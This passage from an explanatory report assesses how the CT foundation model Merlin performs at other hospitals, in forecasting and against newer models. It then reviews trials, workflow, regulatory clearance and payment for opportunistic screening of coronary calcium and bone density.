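The remaining 6,243 outside scans showed the chest. To test Merlin on them, the team froze its image network and trained only a simple final layer, using 57,468 other chest scans from the same hospital. Merlin matched one specialised chest model, CT-FM, and beat two others. This shows that Merlin's embeddings are useful beyond the abdomen once a hospital adds its own labels, but it isn't strictly external validation, because the hospital supplied training data.

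### What this implies for forecasting

We can't subtract the fall in F1 from the forecast's average AUROC of 0.757. The forecast doesn't use text, so differences in how radiologists write would not affect it directly. Thick slices might also harm some forecasts more than others. They barely change the measured average density of a vertebra or total visceral fat, but they can make a small calcium deposit blur into the surrounding tissue.

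X-ray tube voltage could be a bigger problem. The Hounsfield scale fixes only the values of air and water. Calcium and the iodine in contrast dye measure higher at 100 kilovolts than at 120, so the same spine can look denser at the lower voltage. More than a third of Stanford's scans used 100 kilovolts, but almost none of the scans at the two in-state hospitals did. A forecast that depends on bone density could change at another hospital even if the patients were identical. The network may have learned to allow for this from Stanford's mix of voltages. The team could check by comparing results at the two settings.

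The ages of the patients matter too. At the out-of-state hospital they had a standard deviation of 14.5 years, compared with 19.1 at Stanford. Suppose the odds of a diagnosis rise by the same factor with each year of age, and age alone gives an AUROC of 0.70 at Stanford. If ages follow a bell curve, the separation between future cases and other patients shrinks in proportion to the standard deviation:

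$$A_{\text{new}}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{14.5}{19.1}\times\Phi^{-1}(0.70)\right)\approx 0.65$$

The AUROC would fall by 0.05 even though age predicts the disease exactly as well as before. A lower AUROC for Merlin at that hospital would not necessarily mean the network had failed to read the scans.

Merlin could recognise an enlarged spleen at another hospital and still forecast disease poorly there. It learned to predict who gets a diagnosis code at Stanford, and some of what it learned may not apply elsewhere. Another hospital may test its patients less often, use different diagnosis codes or lose touch with more of them. The outside tests make it more plausible that Merlin can read other hospitals' scans, but they didn't measure how well it forecasts disease there.

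### A larger test set than expected

Comparing models is easier within Stanford, because they can all rank the same patients. How much a comparison can show depends on the number of patients. *GreenRFM* (2026), which presents another model trained on scans and reports, describes Merlin's five-year dataset as 2,488 scans, with 656 for training, 589 for validation and 1,243 for testing.

The first number fits Merlin's published counts, since no disease had more than 640 usable scans in the training set. But this version uses half of the scans for testing, while Blankemeier and colleagues describe using 20%.

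If Merlin's published results come from this larger test set, the estimate of 23 to 45 progressors per disease is much too low. Multiplying the training counts by 1,243/656 gives about 130 to 260 progressors. The Hanley–McNeil formula then gives margins of error of ±0.04 to ±0.05 for the six diseases, close to the published ±0.03 to ±0.04. That would mostly explain why the published intervals looked too narrow.

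It would also strengthen the case for Merlin's pretraining. The margin of error on the average AUROC would be about ±0.02 instead of ±0.04 or more. If the errors of Merlin and the ImageNet baseline have a correlation of 0.5, Merlin's lead would be clear for the average, ischemic heart disease and atherosclerotic cardiovascular disease. Its smaller leads for kidney disease and hypertension could still be due to chance. The team could settle this by publishing the test counts.

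### The 2022 three-slice model

The Stanford group's 2022 study used data from 9,154 patients to forecast five of Merlin's six diseases, all except atherosclerotic cardiovascular disease. Its model used only three images from each scan: a cross-section at the third lumbar vertebra, a side view and a front view. Together, these show muscle, fat, the spine and parts of the major organs. One network learned all five forecasts together, as Merlin's does.

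With a tenth of the labels, the older three-slice model kept nearly 99% of the AUROC it reached with all of them, while Merlin kept 94% (0.708 out of 0.757). This suggests that a few well-chosen slices contain a signal that is easy to learn. It doesn't show that the three-slice model is better, because a tenth of its labels may have covered more patients than a tenth of Merlin's, and a low score has less room to fall.

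Blankemeier and colleagues did not include the three-slice model in their comparison of forecasts. They tested networks that read single slices or combine many slices only on other tasks, such as recognising findings and matching scans with reports. We therefore don't know how much reading the whole scan improves a forecast. To measure this, the team would have to use the same training patients and the same test patients for both models. The single-slice heart disease model from 2023 scored about as well as Merlin at the same hospital, which suggests that the gain for that disease would be modest at most.

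The comparison should also account for the 15,331 scans used to pretrain Merlin, which the team kept out of the forecast. If these scans had usable five-year outcomes as often as the held-out scans did (2,488 out of 5,137), about 7,400 of them could have served as labelled examples. Adding those to the 656 training scans would have given the ImageNet baseline about 12 times as many labelled scans to train on.

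The baseline's average AUROC rose from 0.68 to 0.71 when its labels increased tenfold. At that rate, another 12-fold increase would bring it to about 0.74, close to Merlin's 0.757. This is a rough extrapolation from two rounded scores, and Merlin would presumably improve with more labels too, but it suggests that a hospital with thousands of known outcomes would gain less from pretraining than one with a few hundred.

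### Independent tests of the released model

Moreno-Aguado, Magallón and colleagues (2026) ran the most extensive outside test of Merlin's weights in *Learning Robust Visual Features in Computed Tomography Enables Efficient Transfer Learning*. They trained a model called VoxelFM on more than 137,000 CT studies, without any reports, and compared it with Merlin and three other models. They froze all five models and trained only small networks on their embeddings. The table shows AUROCs for Merlin and VoxelFM.

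| Task | Merlin | VoxelFM |
|---|---|---|
| 30 abdominal findings, Stanford scans | 0.810 | 0.797 |
| 18 chest findings | 0.798 | 0.870 |
| COVID-19 | 0.760 | 0.845 |
| Blood clots in the lungs | 0.597 | 0.760 |
| Three-year survival with lung cancer | 0.511 | 0.650 |

Merlin was about as good as VoxelFM on the abdomen, where its training gave it an advantage. It was well ahead of the other three models on the 18 chest findings, which supports the Stanford team's claim that Merlin's embeddings also work on the chest. It was only a little better than guessing on blood clots.

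Merlin did no better than chance on the survival task, which is the closest of these to a forecast. The dataset had only 356 scans, so the 95% interval for Merlin's AUROC is about 0.36 to 0.66, and its difference from VoxelFM could be due to chance. The patients all had lung cancer, and their scans showed the chest. The five-year forecast also depends on fine-tuning the whole network, which Moreno-Aguado and colleagues deliberately avoided. The result is therefore weak evidence of how Merlin would forecast diabetes from an abdominal scan.

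More worryingly, in their test with fewer labels, Merlin's AUROC for COVID-19 fell from 0.76 to 0.54 when the training scans were cut to 184, a fifth of the total, while VoxelFM still scored 0.74. In the Stanford forecast, however, Merlin did much better than chance with a tenth of the labels. Its ability to learn from few examples may therefore depend on the task, the part of the body or the type of training.

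*Virtual-Eyes* (2025) reports a similar failure with low-dose chest scans, where Merlin's AUROC for lung cancer stayed between 0.50 and 0.60 even after software cleaned up the scans. The paper attributes this to the difference between abdominal and chest anatomy. Together, the two studies suggest that a hospital shouldn't expect Merlin's frozen embeddings to predict an outcome just because they contain information about many visible findings.

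### Percival and other newer models

Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania built Percival, a CT model with a similar purpose. Penn Medicine's *AI model can uncover unseen health issues in CT scans* (2026) announced it on 16 October 2026, alongside a study in npj Digital Medicine. The team used about 400,000 scans from roughly 50,000 patients in the Penn Medicine BioBank, which links health data from more than 350,000 people.

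Percival's dataset has 26 times as many scans as Merlin's pretraining dataset, but fewer than five times as many patients. It averages eight scans per patient, compared with 1.4 for Merlin's. Repeated scans may help a model learn how a disease changes the body, but they vary less than the same number of scans from different people.

According to Penn Medicine, Percival detects traces of atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat) and chronic kidney disease. It also detected pancreatic cancer, cirrhosis and bacterial pneumonia much more reliably than TotalSegmentator, a program mainly used to outline organs. Charles Kahn, a radiologist on the team, says the model can predict major heart and liver complications and how disease will progress.

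The announcement gives no AUROCs, time windows or counts of patients who later became ill, so it doesn't show whether Percival forecasts disease better than Merlin. Even with AUROCs, comparing results from different hospitals would mix differences between models with differences between patients. Running both models on the same scans would be more useful, and their public code makes that easier. Penn's researchers hope to begin testing Percival for clinical use in early 2027 and are also looking at models trained at several institutions.

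A larger training set probably helps, but we don't know how much it helps forecasts. Blankemeier and colleagues fitted a curve to Merlin's average AUROC on current-visit codes, with D as the number of scans used in pretraining:

$$\text{AUROC}=0.479\,D^{0.0568}$$

Each doubling of D, the number of training scans, multiplies the AUROC by 1.04. With 400,000 scans, the formula gives an AUROC of 0.997, which is implausibly high, so the gains must level off at some point. The team didn't fit a curve for the five-year forecast. *Generalist CT Foundation Models for Liver Tumor Differentiation* (2026) tests Merlin alongside RADAR, another model trained on about 400,000 abdominal scans, but the task is to identify tumours already present.

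Another way to improve forecasts is to pretrain on what happened to patients after the scan. The codes used in Merlin's pretraining all came from the same hospital visit as the scan. *Time-to-Event Pretraining for 3D Medical Imaging* (2024) instead used 18,945 chest scans linked to 225 million events in patients' records, with a median follow-up of five years. The network learned 8,192 tasks that involved predicting whether and when an event would happen.

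Like Cox regression, this method can use patients whose records stop early. In the simplest version, the network predicts a constant yearly rate λ for an event, and a patient observed for t years contributes

$$\delta\log\lambda-\lambda t$$

to the quantity that training tries to increase. Here δ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if the record stopped first. Ben, the invented patient who received a kidney disease code 2.4 years after his scan, contributes log λ − 2.4λ. Dev, whose records stopped after 2.8 years without a code, contributes −2.8λ. Training therefore lowers Dev's predicted rate, because he is known to have gone 2.8 years without a diagnosis.

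### Fine-tuning at each hospital

The Stanford team encourages users to fine-tune Merlin on their own data, according to NIH. This makes sense because local training lets the network adjust to a hospital's scanners, patients and coding habits. But fine-tuning produces a different model, so a hospital needs to test its own version and can't rely on Stanford's 0.757.

Kartika and colleagues adapted the model to the Taiwanese hospital using a dataset of 3,599 scans from 2,144 patients. They trained it on 2,124 of the scans and their reports, and used the liver cancer labels only to choose settings and measure results. When they adjusted every weight, the model recognised liver cancer with an AUROC of 0.82, but it began to overfit within a few passes through the data.

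They also tried a cheaper method, low-rank adaptation, which freezes the original weights and learns a small correction:

$$W'=W_0+BA$$

If W₀ is a grid of 1,000 by 1,000 weights, B can be 1,000 by 2 and A can be 2 by 1,000, so training adjusts 4,000 numbers instead of a million. With about 1% of the weights adjustable, the model reached an AUROC of 0.79 and kept more of its ability on other tasks. Both results were better than Merlin's before adaptation, but well below the average of 0.95 that a review found for models trained directly on liver cancer labels.

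A hospital could adapt Merlin to its scans and reports in this way without waiting for any outcomes. Adapting the forecasts takes longer because the final stage needs patients with five years of follow-up. In December 2026, the newest usable scans date from December 2021. A hospital that has no linked records and starts collecting them now would have its first complete five-year outcomes in December 2031, and it may have replaced some of its scanners by then.

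A hospital would also need about 5,300 scans that are at least five years old to get 68 from patients later diagnosed with osteoporosis for training, as Stanford had, and 200 for testing, the suggested minimum for a precise calibration curve. This estimate assumes that about one scan in 20 comes from such a patient. In Merlin's five-year dataset, these patients accounted for 68 of the 656 training scans, and just under half of the held-out scans were in that dataset.

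Training with only ten cases, as in Stanford's small training set, would reduce the number of scans needed to about 4,200. The saving is only a fifth because most of the cases are needed for testing. Hospitals whose patients often move or get care elsewhere would need more scans, since fewer of their records would cover five years.

A hospital could test the Stanford forecast unchanged before fine-tuning the model. If the model ranks patients well but its predicted risks are too high or too low, the hospital can correct those risks without retraining the network. If the ranking is poor, the hospital can use some of the same patients to fine-tune the model and keep the rest for a new test. It should put all scans from one patient in the same group, as Kartika and colleagues did.

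## Would screening scans already taken help patients?

Randomised trials have shown that doctors prescribe more statins when told that software has found calcium in a patient's heart arteries on an old chest scan. The trials have not yet shown that these patients have fewer heart attacks. A similar trial for osteoporosis measured diagnoses and treatment, not fractures. Nobody has published a trial of acting on Merlin's five-year forecast.

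### From a flag to a benefit

A flag helps a patient only if it reaches someone who will act on it and a test then confirms the disease. The patient also has to start treatment and stay on it, and the treatment has to prevent harm. The table gives the usual tests and care for Merlin's six diseases.

| Disease | Confirming test | Treatment | Prevention if the test is normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronic kidney disease | Creatinine in the blood and protein in the urine, repeated after three months | Blood pressure drugs that protect the kidneys, SGLT2 inhibitors, statins | Controlling blood pressure and blood sugar, avoiding drugs that harm the kidneys |
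| Diabetes | HbA1c or fasting blood sugar, usually repeated | Diet, metformin and other drugs that lower blood sugar | Weight loss, exercise, sometimes metformin |
| Hypertension | Repeated readings, preferably at home | Blood pressure tablets | Less salt and alcohol, weight loss, exercise |
| Ischemic heart disease | A stress test or a CT scan of the coronary arteries, usually for people with symptoms | Statins, aspirin, drugs for chest pain, sometimes a stent or surgery | Stopping smoking, lower blood pressure, statins for people at high enough risk |
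| Atherosclerotic cardiovascular disease | Ultrasound or CT of the affected arteries | Statins, drugs that prevent clots, sometimes surgery | The same as for ischemic heart disease |
| Osteoporosis | Bone density scan, or a fracture typical of weak bone | Bisphosphonates and other bone drugs | Exercise, enough calcium and vitamin D, preventing falls |

All six diseases have effective treatments, but that doesn't prove searching for them early helps. There is some direct evidence that it does for osteoporosis. In SCOOP, a British trial of about 12,500 women aged 70 to 85, 2.6% of those invited for screening broke a hip within five years, compared with 3.5% of the others, but screening did not clearly reduce fractures overall. The evidence for diabetes is less encouraging. In the ADDITION-Cambridge trial, English general practices invited people at high risk of diabetes for screening. About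 ten years later, death rates were no lower than in practices that had not offered it.

A new diagnosis can also change a patient's other treatment. The 2026 American guideline on blood fats, in Guideline Central's *Dyslipidemia 2026* (2026), recommends drugs for people aged 40 to 75 with diabetes to lower their LDL cholesterol, the type that builds up in artery walls. People with undiagnosed diabetes miss out on those drugs as well.

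### Telling doctors about coronary calcium

The best trials concern calcium in the coronary arteries, which is visible on an ordinary chest CT scan. The first, NOTIFY-1, took place in Stanford's health system. Software searched chest scans from 2014 to 2019 and found calcium in 424 of 2,113 patients with no known artery disease and no previous statin prescription. Chart review and exclusions reduced the 424 to 194, and a radiologist confirmed calcium in 173 of them. For half of these 173, the team sent both the patient and their doctor a picture of the calcium and the guideline advice on statins.

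In *AI Detection of Incidental Coronary Artery Calcium to Enhance Cardiovascular Disease Prevention*, Huck, Blair and colleagues (2026) report a larger trial, AI INFORM, at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston. They enrolled 660 people aged 40 to 75 who had calcium on a chest scan from the previous three years. Doctors in the notification group received an alert in the patient's electronic record and an email.

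| | NOTIFY-1 | AI INFORM |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 173 | 660 |
| Who received the notice | Doctor and patient | Doctor |
| What the trial counted | Statin prescription | Starting or increasing any drug for blood fats |
| At six months, notified | 51.2% | 42.5% |
| At six months, usual care | 6.9% | 10.1% |
| At 12 months, notified | | 62.7% |
| At 12 months, usual care | | 19.1% |
| Heart tests, notified | 15.1% | 16.6% |
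| Heart tests, usual care | 2.3% | 16.9% |

In AI INFORM, one additional patient received new or stronger treatment for roughly every two or three notices. That is a far larger effect on prescribing than most computer alerts have, perhaps because statins are cheap and familiar and doctors can prescribe them without further tests.

The two trials had different results on whether a notice leads to more heart tests. In NOTIFY-1, 13 of the 86 notified patients had a heart test, compared with 2 of the 87 others. Patients in that trial received the picture themselves, and some may have asked for a test. In AI INFORM, about one in six patients in each group had heart imaging, so the notices don't seem to have added any. A hospital that writes to patients directly should probably plan for some additional testing.

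AI INFORM is limited by its single centre and by partial funding from Nanox.AI, which makes the software. Unexpectedly, nine patients died in the notification group and two in the usual care group (P = 0.035), though only four of the nine deaths and one of the two were cardiovascular. Cholesterol treatment is an unlikely cause, and with about 20 P values reported, one this low could easily arise by chance. But the result does not support the idea that notification saves lives within a year.

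A later Stanford trial, NOTIFY-PICTURE, tested notification in real time instead of years after the scan, again with statin prescriptions as the outcome (Dudum, Jain and colleagues, 2025, *Effects of Real-Time Notification of AI-Detected Incidental Coronary Artery Calcium*). The team included Akshay Chaudhari, the senior author of the Merlin study. The American College of Cardiology's *ACCEL Lite* (2026), in its introduction to an interview about the trial, still describes how best to use such findings to improve care as a question for research.

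The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) has its own calcium model, which its researchers tested on chest scans from VA hospitals. VA could run a very large trial because it has more than nine million enrolled veterans and millions of chest scans with linked outcomes. The published work covers measuring calcium and estimating risk, but not whether acting on the results helped veterans. Mass General Brigham, whose researchers took part, notes that the team developed the model only on veterans and still hopes to test it in the general population.

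### Do more prescriptions mean fewer heart attacks?

The cholesterol results from AI INFORM allow a rough estimate. Over 12 months, LDL fell by an average of 17 mg/dL in the notification group and 4 mg/dL in the usual care group, a difference of 13. In large statin trials, each reduction of 39 mg/dL lowered the rate of heart attacks, strokes and similar events by about 22%. For a difference of 13, the rate should therefore be multiplied by

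$$0.78^{13/39}\approx 0.92$$

That is 8% fewer events. If 100 of every 1,000 such patients would otherwise have an event over ten years, notifying the doctors of all 1,000 would prevent about eight. The 8% is an average across patients who started treatment because of the notice, who benefit more, and patients whose treatment stayed the same, who don't benefit.

AI INFORM could not have detected an effect of this size. At a rate of 1% a year, its 325 notified patients would have about three events in the first year, and notification would prevent a quarter of one. The number of patients needed in each group, for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% level, is about

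$$n=\frac{7.84\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

$p_1$ and $p_2$ are the shares of patients in the two groups who have an event. If they are 10% and 9.2%, n is about 21,000 per group, so the trial would need over 42,000 patients.

Stanford plans a trial of nearly that size. According to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *NOTIFY (New Observations Taking Information From Yesterday)*, it will enrol an estimated 40,000 people who had a scan to check for lung cancer, have a calcium score above 100, and take no cholesterol-lowering drug. It will count deaths, heart attacks and strokes. Doctors in the comparison group will receive a reminder of the prevention guidelines but no scan results. This is a stricter comparison than usual care because it separates the value of the calcium finding from the value of prompting a doctor to think about prevention. BiotechHunter's *NOTIFY (New Observations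 Taking Information From Yesterday)* lists a start date of March 2026 and an expected completion date of June 2032 for the main results. The review *Coronary artery calcium score* describes a plan to follow NOTIFY-PICTURE's patients for ten years, which should eventually provide data on health outcomes too.

Until then, the nearest evidence comes from people who had a heart scan specifically to measure calcium. *Management of Coronary Artery Calcium and Coronary CTA Findings* describes the St Francis trial, in which 1,007 people with unusually high calcium for their age and sex took either a low-dose statin or a placebo. Major cardiovascular events occurred in 6.9% of the statin group and 9.9% of the placebo group, a difference that could still be due to chance (P = 0.08). Among those with a calcium score above 400, the statin reduced events by 42%, or 6.3 percentage points. That fits the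 idea that people with the most plaque gain the most from treatment, but it comes from one subgroup of a fairly small trial.

CorCal Outcomes, a more recent trial in the United States, tested whether a calcium scan is a better basis for prescribing statins than the pooled cohort equations. AlphaGalileo's *New data presented on the use of coronary artery calcium for cardiovascular risk assessment* (2026) gives the results for 5,772 people with a mean age of 64. After 4.2 years, 2.7% of each group had died, had a heart attack or stroke, or needed a procedure to reopen an artery. The hazard ratio was 0.99, but with so few events its 95% confidence interval ran from 0.71 to 1.38. The result therefore does not rule out that using calcium scans reduced events by more than a quarter or increased them by more than a third.

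The prescribing figures help explain why the groups did equally well. Doctors using the risk score received a recommendation to start a statin more than three times as often as those using calcium, but only 23% of the patients with that recommendation kept taking the drug, compared with 62% in the calcium group. So for every 62 patients who kept taking a statin in the calcium group, at least 69 did in the risk score group. With such similar numbers, a large difference in heart attacks would have been surprising.

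This suggests a benefit that counting prescriptions would not show. People may be more willing to take a drug if they know they have plaque, and those without calcium may avoid a drug they don't need. ROBINSCA, a trial of 43,447 people described in the same review as NOTIFY-PICTURE, also found that calcium scanning reduced the number of people advised to take preventive drugs and improved adherence. Merlin's score might not motivate patients in the same way, because it doesn't come with a picture of what is wrong, as a calcium scan does.

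### Fractures and low bone density

A British evaluation of software that looks for fractured vertebrae shows how findings get lost even when the software works. In *Comparison of radiology augmented vs asynchronous implementation of AI enabled Vertebral Fracture reporting*, Kimmel, Chisholm and colleagues (2026) analysed 10,679 CT scans taken for any reason over a year. The software flagged 1,311, and a specialist in bone imaging confirmed a fracture in 946, or 72.2% of those flagged.

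The radiologists who wrote the ordinary reports could see the software's markings, but they left out the fracture in 20.9% of the flagged scans where the specialist confirmed one, so those patients got no referral to the service that treats people with weak bones. Trainees missed only 5.8%, while radiologists working for outside companies missed 45.6% and temporary staff missed 48.4%. Kimmel and colleagues suggest several reasons, including time pressure, focus on the question the scan was ordered to answer, and doubt about who should refer the patient. They recommend that a specialist review every flagged scan separately. Two of the four authors work for the software's maker, but the results don't support installing the software on its own.

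The main randomised trial for low bone density used chest X-rays instead of CT. Lin, Tsai and colleagues (2024), in *Osteoporotic Precise Screening Using Chest Radiography and Artificial Neural Network*, applied a model to X-rays of 40,658 people in Taiwan aged 40 or over who had never had a bone density scan. The model rated 4,912 of them as high risk. The team offered half of this high-risk group a free bone density scan and gave the other half usual care. Doctors diagnosed osteoporosis in 11.1% of those offered a scan and 1.1% of those given usual care.

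However, only 12.8% of the people offered the free scan had one. Three quarters of those scanned had osteoporosis. If the same were true of everyone in the group, about 1,850 people had the disease and the trial found 272 of them, or 15%. AuntMinnie's *AI could improve DEXA screening for osteoporosis* reports that the odds of starting treatment were 5.3 times as high in the group offered scans. The published results do not include fractures.

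Low uptake can matter more than the model's accuracy. The table shows what happens to 100 people with osteoporosis who have been correctly flagged. The middle column uses the share of fractures that the British radiologists reported and the uptake of scans in Taiwan, and assumes that half of those tested start treatment. Both columns assume a 5% risk of breaking a hip within five years and a drug that lowers that risk by 40%.

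| Step | With the losses seen in studies | If every step worked |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly flagged | 100 | 100 |
| Reported and referred | 79 | 100 |
| Has a bone density scan | 10 | 100 |
| Starts treatment | 5 | 100 |
| Hip fractures prevented in five years | 0.1 | 2 |

The table is only an illustration, because its rates come from different countries and types of image. But better follow-up could increase the benefit up to 20-fold, while Merlin's measured lead over the ImageNet baseline would increase the number of correct flags by about a sixth.

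A smaller study suggests that even mentioning the finding in the radiology report helps. *Artificial intelligence, explainable deep learning, and generative models for osteoporosis* describes 987 patients assessed by Rho, another tool for X-rays. Among flagged patients, 12% received a new diagnosis of osteoporosis when the radiologist reported the flag, compared with 5% when the radiologist did not. The comparison was not randomized, and radiologists may have mentioned the most obvious cases. A study at Linköping University Hospital in Sweden is closer to Merlin's setting because its software looks for fractures in chest and abdominal scans. The study's BiotechHunter entry, *Effectiveness of Implementation of Opportunistic AI-screening for Vertebral Fractures in Clinical Practice*, lists 10,500 participants and a completion date of February 2026.

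### Why use existing scans?

Using existing scans spares patients an extra appointment and radiation, and reaches people who would never respond to an invitation. Only 11–18% of eligible Americans keep up with bone density screening, according to Applied Radiology's *Opportunistic CT Could Double Osteoporosis Screening Rates, Reduce Costs* (2025). In traditional Medicare, which mainly covers people aged 65 and over, using existing CT scans that show the upper lumbar spine would raise the screening rate by 113%.

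The savings depend on how many patients receive treatment. HealthDay's *Opportunistic CT Bone Density Screening Improves Osteoporosis Screening Rate* reports that the patients in the same study would avoid more than $17 million in medical costs if doctors used only their scans without contrast dye. That figure assumes successful treatment of every eligible person. If only 15% received treatment, the saving would be about $2.5 million, before subtracting the cost of the software and follow-up.

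Existing scans might also help people who lack access to other tests. Researchers quoted by AuntMinnie said that barriers to bone density scans have limited diagnosis and treatment, particularly among minority and underserved patients. Someone without a regular doctor may still have a CT scan in an emergency department, but whether they benefit depends on whether someone finds them afterwards and whether they can afford the next test. A trial listed by UCLA combines notices about coronary calcium with help arranging care. It admits only people who have visited an eligible doctor in the health system in the past two years and meet at least one further condition, such as a recent cholesterol test. That rule is sensible for a trial, but it excludes many of the people opportunistic screening is meant to help.

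Screening existing scans would not help people who never have a CT scan. CT use varies with illness, insurance and distance from a hospital, so such a programme cannot replace inviting everyone at risk to be screened. A hospital could reduce the gap in who benefits by using the scans alongside ordinary screening and checking who completes follow-up.

### False alarms, overdiagnosis and consent

Reusing an existing scan adds no radiation, but follow-up tests can. *Coronary Artery Calcification on Non-Cardiac Gated CT Thorax Scans* suggests that some hospital patients with moderate or severe incidental calcium should have a further CT scan of the coronary arteries. That scan involves both radiation and contrast dye. For most of Merlin's other diseases, a false alarm leads only to a simple test and some worry.

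False alarms still matter, since two thirds of the flags in the earlier example of 1,000 patients were wrong. The single-purpose tools do better partly because a specialist can check the image and reject mistakes. In NOTIFY-1, a radiologist rejected 21 of the 194 calcium findings before anyone contacted a patient. A radiologist can't check Merlin's score this way, because the score doesn't correspond to a particular feature in the image. Only testing the patient can show that a flag for existing disease was wrong, and a flag for future disease can take five years to disprove.

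Overdiagnosis is a different problem, in which the diagnosis is correct but the disease would never have harmed the patient. An 84-year-old man with slightly reduced kidney function may die of something else long before his kidneys would fail. Diagnosing him would then lead to more appointments and perhaps more tablets, without giving him any extra years of healthy life. Many of Merlin's patients are seriously ill, so the risk of overdiagnosis is considerable. Huck and colleagues excluded people with life-limiting conditions from AI INFORM, and the planned trial of 40,000 people excludes anyone expected to live less than two years. A hospital using Merlin could apply similar rules.

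Anxiety may be a smaller concern than it seems. The ROBINSCA trial compared calcium scans with ordinary risk assessment and found no effect on quality of life or clinically relevant anxiety. However, its participants had agreed to join a screening trial, unlike a patient who comes to hospital with suspected appendicitis and later receives a letter about diabetes.

Radiologists already report unexpected findings without asking the patient first, and few people would want them to keep quiet about a tumour. A five-year forecast is harder to justify because it is a probability, not something the radiologist has seen. The patient may prefer not to know, and a risk score in a medical record could complicate an application for life insurance. A hospital could explain the screening when it schedules a scan and let people opt out. This would not work well in an emergency, when the patient is in pain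 and the staff are rushed, so the hospital may need to ask after the scan, before it runs the software.

### What would a hospital need?

The hospital first has to test the model on its own patients. Most of the remaining work is organisational. Software has to select suitable scans, remove people who already have the disease or are receiving treatment, and send the remaining flagged cases to a named person. In NOTIFY-1, chart review and other exclusions removed 230 of the 424 patients in whom the software had found calcium.

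It is often unclear who that named person should be. An emergency doctor may order the scan and never see the patient again. The radiologist may work for a company in another city, and the family doctor may not know about the scan. If nobody is clearly responsible, the hospital could have a warning on record that no one acted on, which is bad for the patient and a legal risk for the hospital.

At NYU Langone Health, a hospital system in New York, the electronic record automatically adds patients to a work list when software finds low bone density on a CT scan. A bone health team contacts every patient on the list, arranges a bone density scan, and refers those who need treatment to a specialist, according to RSNA. The bone density scan is necessary partly because insurers want it before they approve medication. If insurers accepted the CT result, some patients could skip the bone density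 scan.

Such a team has to be large enough to handle the flags. The British fracture software flagged 1,311 scans in a year, about five per working day. At the 80% specificity used earlier, a hospital that used Merlin to screen 10,000 patients a year for one disease could have ten flags per working day. A stricter threshold would reduce the team's work but miss more cases.

The most thorough public assessment of these demands is *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies to aid opportunistic detection of vertebral fragility fractures* (2025), from NICE, the body that advises Britain's National Health Service (NHS) on which treatments and devices to use. The guidance allows the NHS to use five CT tools for three years while their makers collect more evidence. NICE's committee expected more referrals for bone density scans, which are already in short supply, and heard that one tool had significantly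 increased the workload at a large NHS trust. The committee also warned that accuracy could be lower for younger people and ethnic minorities if the training data included too few of them.

NICE found little evidence on whether patients received treatment after the software detected a fracture. For its economic model, it assumed that only 15% would, based on a small survey of experts, and that a generic tool would cost £7.36 per scan. If those figures applied to the 10,679 British scans, the software would cost about £79,000, or £83 per confirmed fracture and roughly £550 per person treated. This excludes staff time and further tests, and some of these fractures would have been found anyway. The committee still thought the tools could plausibly be worth the money, partly because the model covered only one year and so left out most of the fractures that treatment might prevent.

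A hospital also has to keep checking the software once it is in use, because scanners and patients change. In 2026 the American College of Radiology (ACR) approved a practice parameter, a formal guide to good practice, for imaging departments that use AI. The ICE Community reports that the college also runs Assess-AI, a registry that helps departments monitor how well their tools perform.

### Which tools have clearance and payment in the US?

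Several single-purpose tools already have clearance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). They usually get it through the 510(k) process, in which a company shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. One, Bunkerhill BMD, estimates bone density from abdominal CT scans. Diagnostic Imaging reports that two of Merlin's authors, Chaudhari and Blankemeier, developed its algorithm. The FDA's clearance letter, reproduced by the software firm Innolitics (2025), is dated 8 April 2025. A related Stanford tool that measures the abdominal aorta also has clearance.

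Bunkerhill BMD had a sensitivity of 81.0%, a specificity of 78.4% and a positive predictive value of 73.6% in the test reported to the FDA, according to Innolitics. Those figures imply that about 43% of the test patients had low bone density. If only 15% of a hospital's patients had it, the positive predictive value would fall to about 40%. The tool also works only on scans without contrast dye, so a hospital could not use it on most scans like those used to train Merlin.

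According to the FDA's description of this category of bone software, in Innolitics' *Radiology Software For Opportunistic Evaluation Of Low Bone Mineral Density*, the software cannot be used to rule out low bone density. Patients it does not flag should therefore still have ordinary screening when it is due.

Other tools combine several measurements. In January 2026 the FDA cleared AI-CVD, which has ten modules for measuring such things as coronary calcium, fat around the heart and liver density (Hall, 2026, *FDA Clears AI Software for Opportunistic Multisystem Computed Tomography Screening*). Its permitted use excludes forecasts like Merlin's, because the device gives measurements to a doctor and "does not provide diagnostic interpretation or risk prediction", according to the indications published by Innolitics.

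Clearance for scans with contrast dye is newer. By April 2026, the FDA had cleared two Bunkerhill tools that measure calcium in the coronary arteries and the aortic valve on chest scans with dye, according to Hall's *FDA Clears CT-Based AI Software...* (2026). This kind of screening may extend beyond chest scans, since researchers at NYU Langone have also looked for coronary calcium in 3,662 abdominal scans, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *‘Opportunistic screening’ in radiology*.

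Payment is patchy, as the table shows.

| Analysis of an existing scan | Payer | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Coronary or aortic valve calcium, chest CT (code G0680) | Medicare | Pays hospitals about $15.50 per outpatient analysis from April 2026 |
| Bone strength by biomechanical CT (codes 0555T–0558T) | Medicare | National coverage, implemented from October 2026 |
| Bone density or fractures by AI (code 0691T) | Cigna, a private insurer | Not covered |
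| Bone strength by computer modelling (code 0743T) | Cigna | Not covered |

Nanox's *Coding and Reimbursement Guide* lists the calcium payment. AuntMinnie's *New CPT codes established for biomechanical CT* reports the bone strength coverage, based on information from O.N. Diagnostics, which makes the test. Medicare patients pay nothing towards the bone strength test. Cigna doesn't cover either kind of bone analysis on an existing scan for any reason, so two patients with the same scan and the same software could receive different bills.

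A payment of $15.50 covers the analysis but not a nurse's time tracing patients. Fierce Healthcare reports that Bunkerhill has heart screening programmes at more than ten health systems, and that the extra cost is one obstacle to expanding them. Stempniak's *Breaking down the barriers to ‘opportunistic,’ population health-focused CT screening* quotes Pickhardt and other radiologists, who argue that hospitals would probably adopt a tool without direct payment if it improved outcomes at no extra cost. That may be true of a system that also pays for treatment if the patient later has a heart attack, but a hospital that earns money from each procedure has less reason to invest.

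### What do professional bodies recommend?

The recommendations are strongest for coronary calcium. American societies for heart CT and chest radiology want radiologists to grade it as none, mild, moderate or severe on all ordinary chest CT scans. British imaging societies have a similar scale and suggest wording for the radiologist's report.

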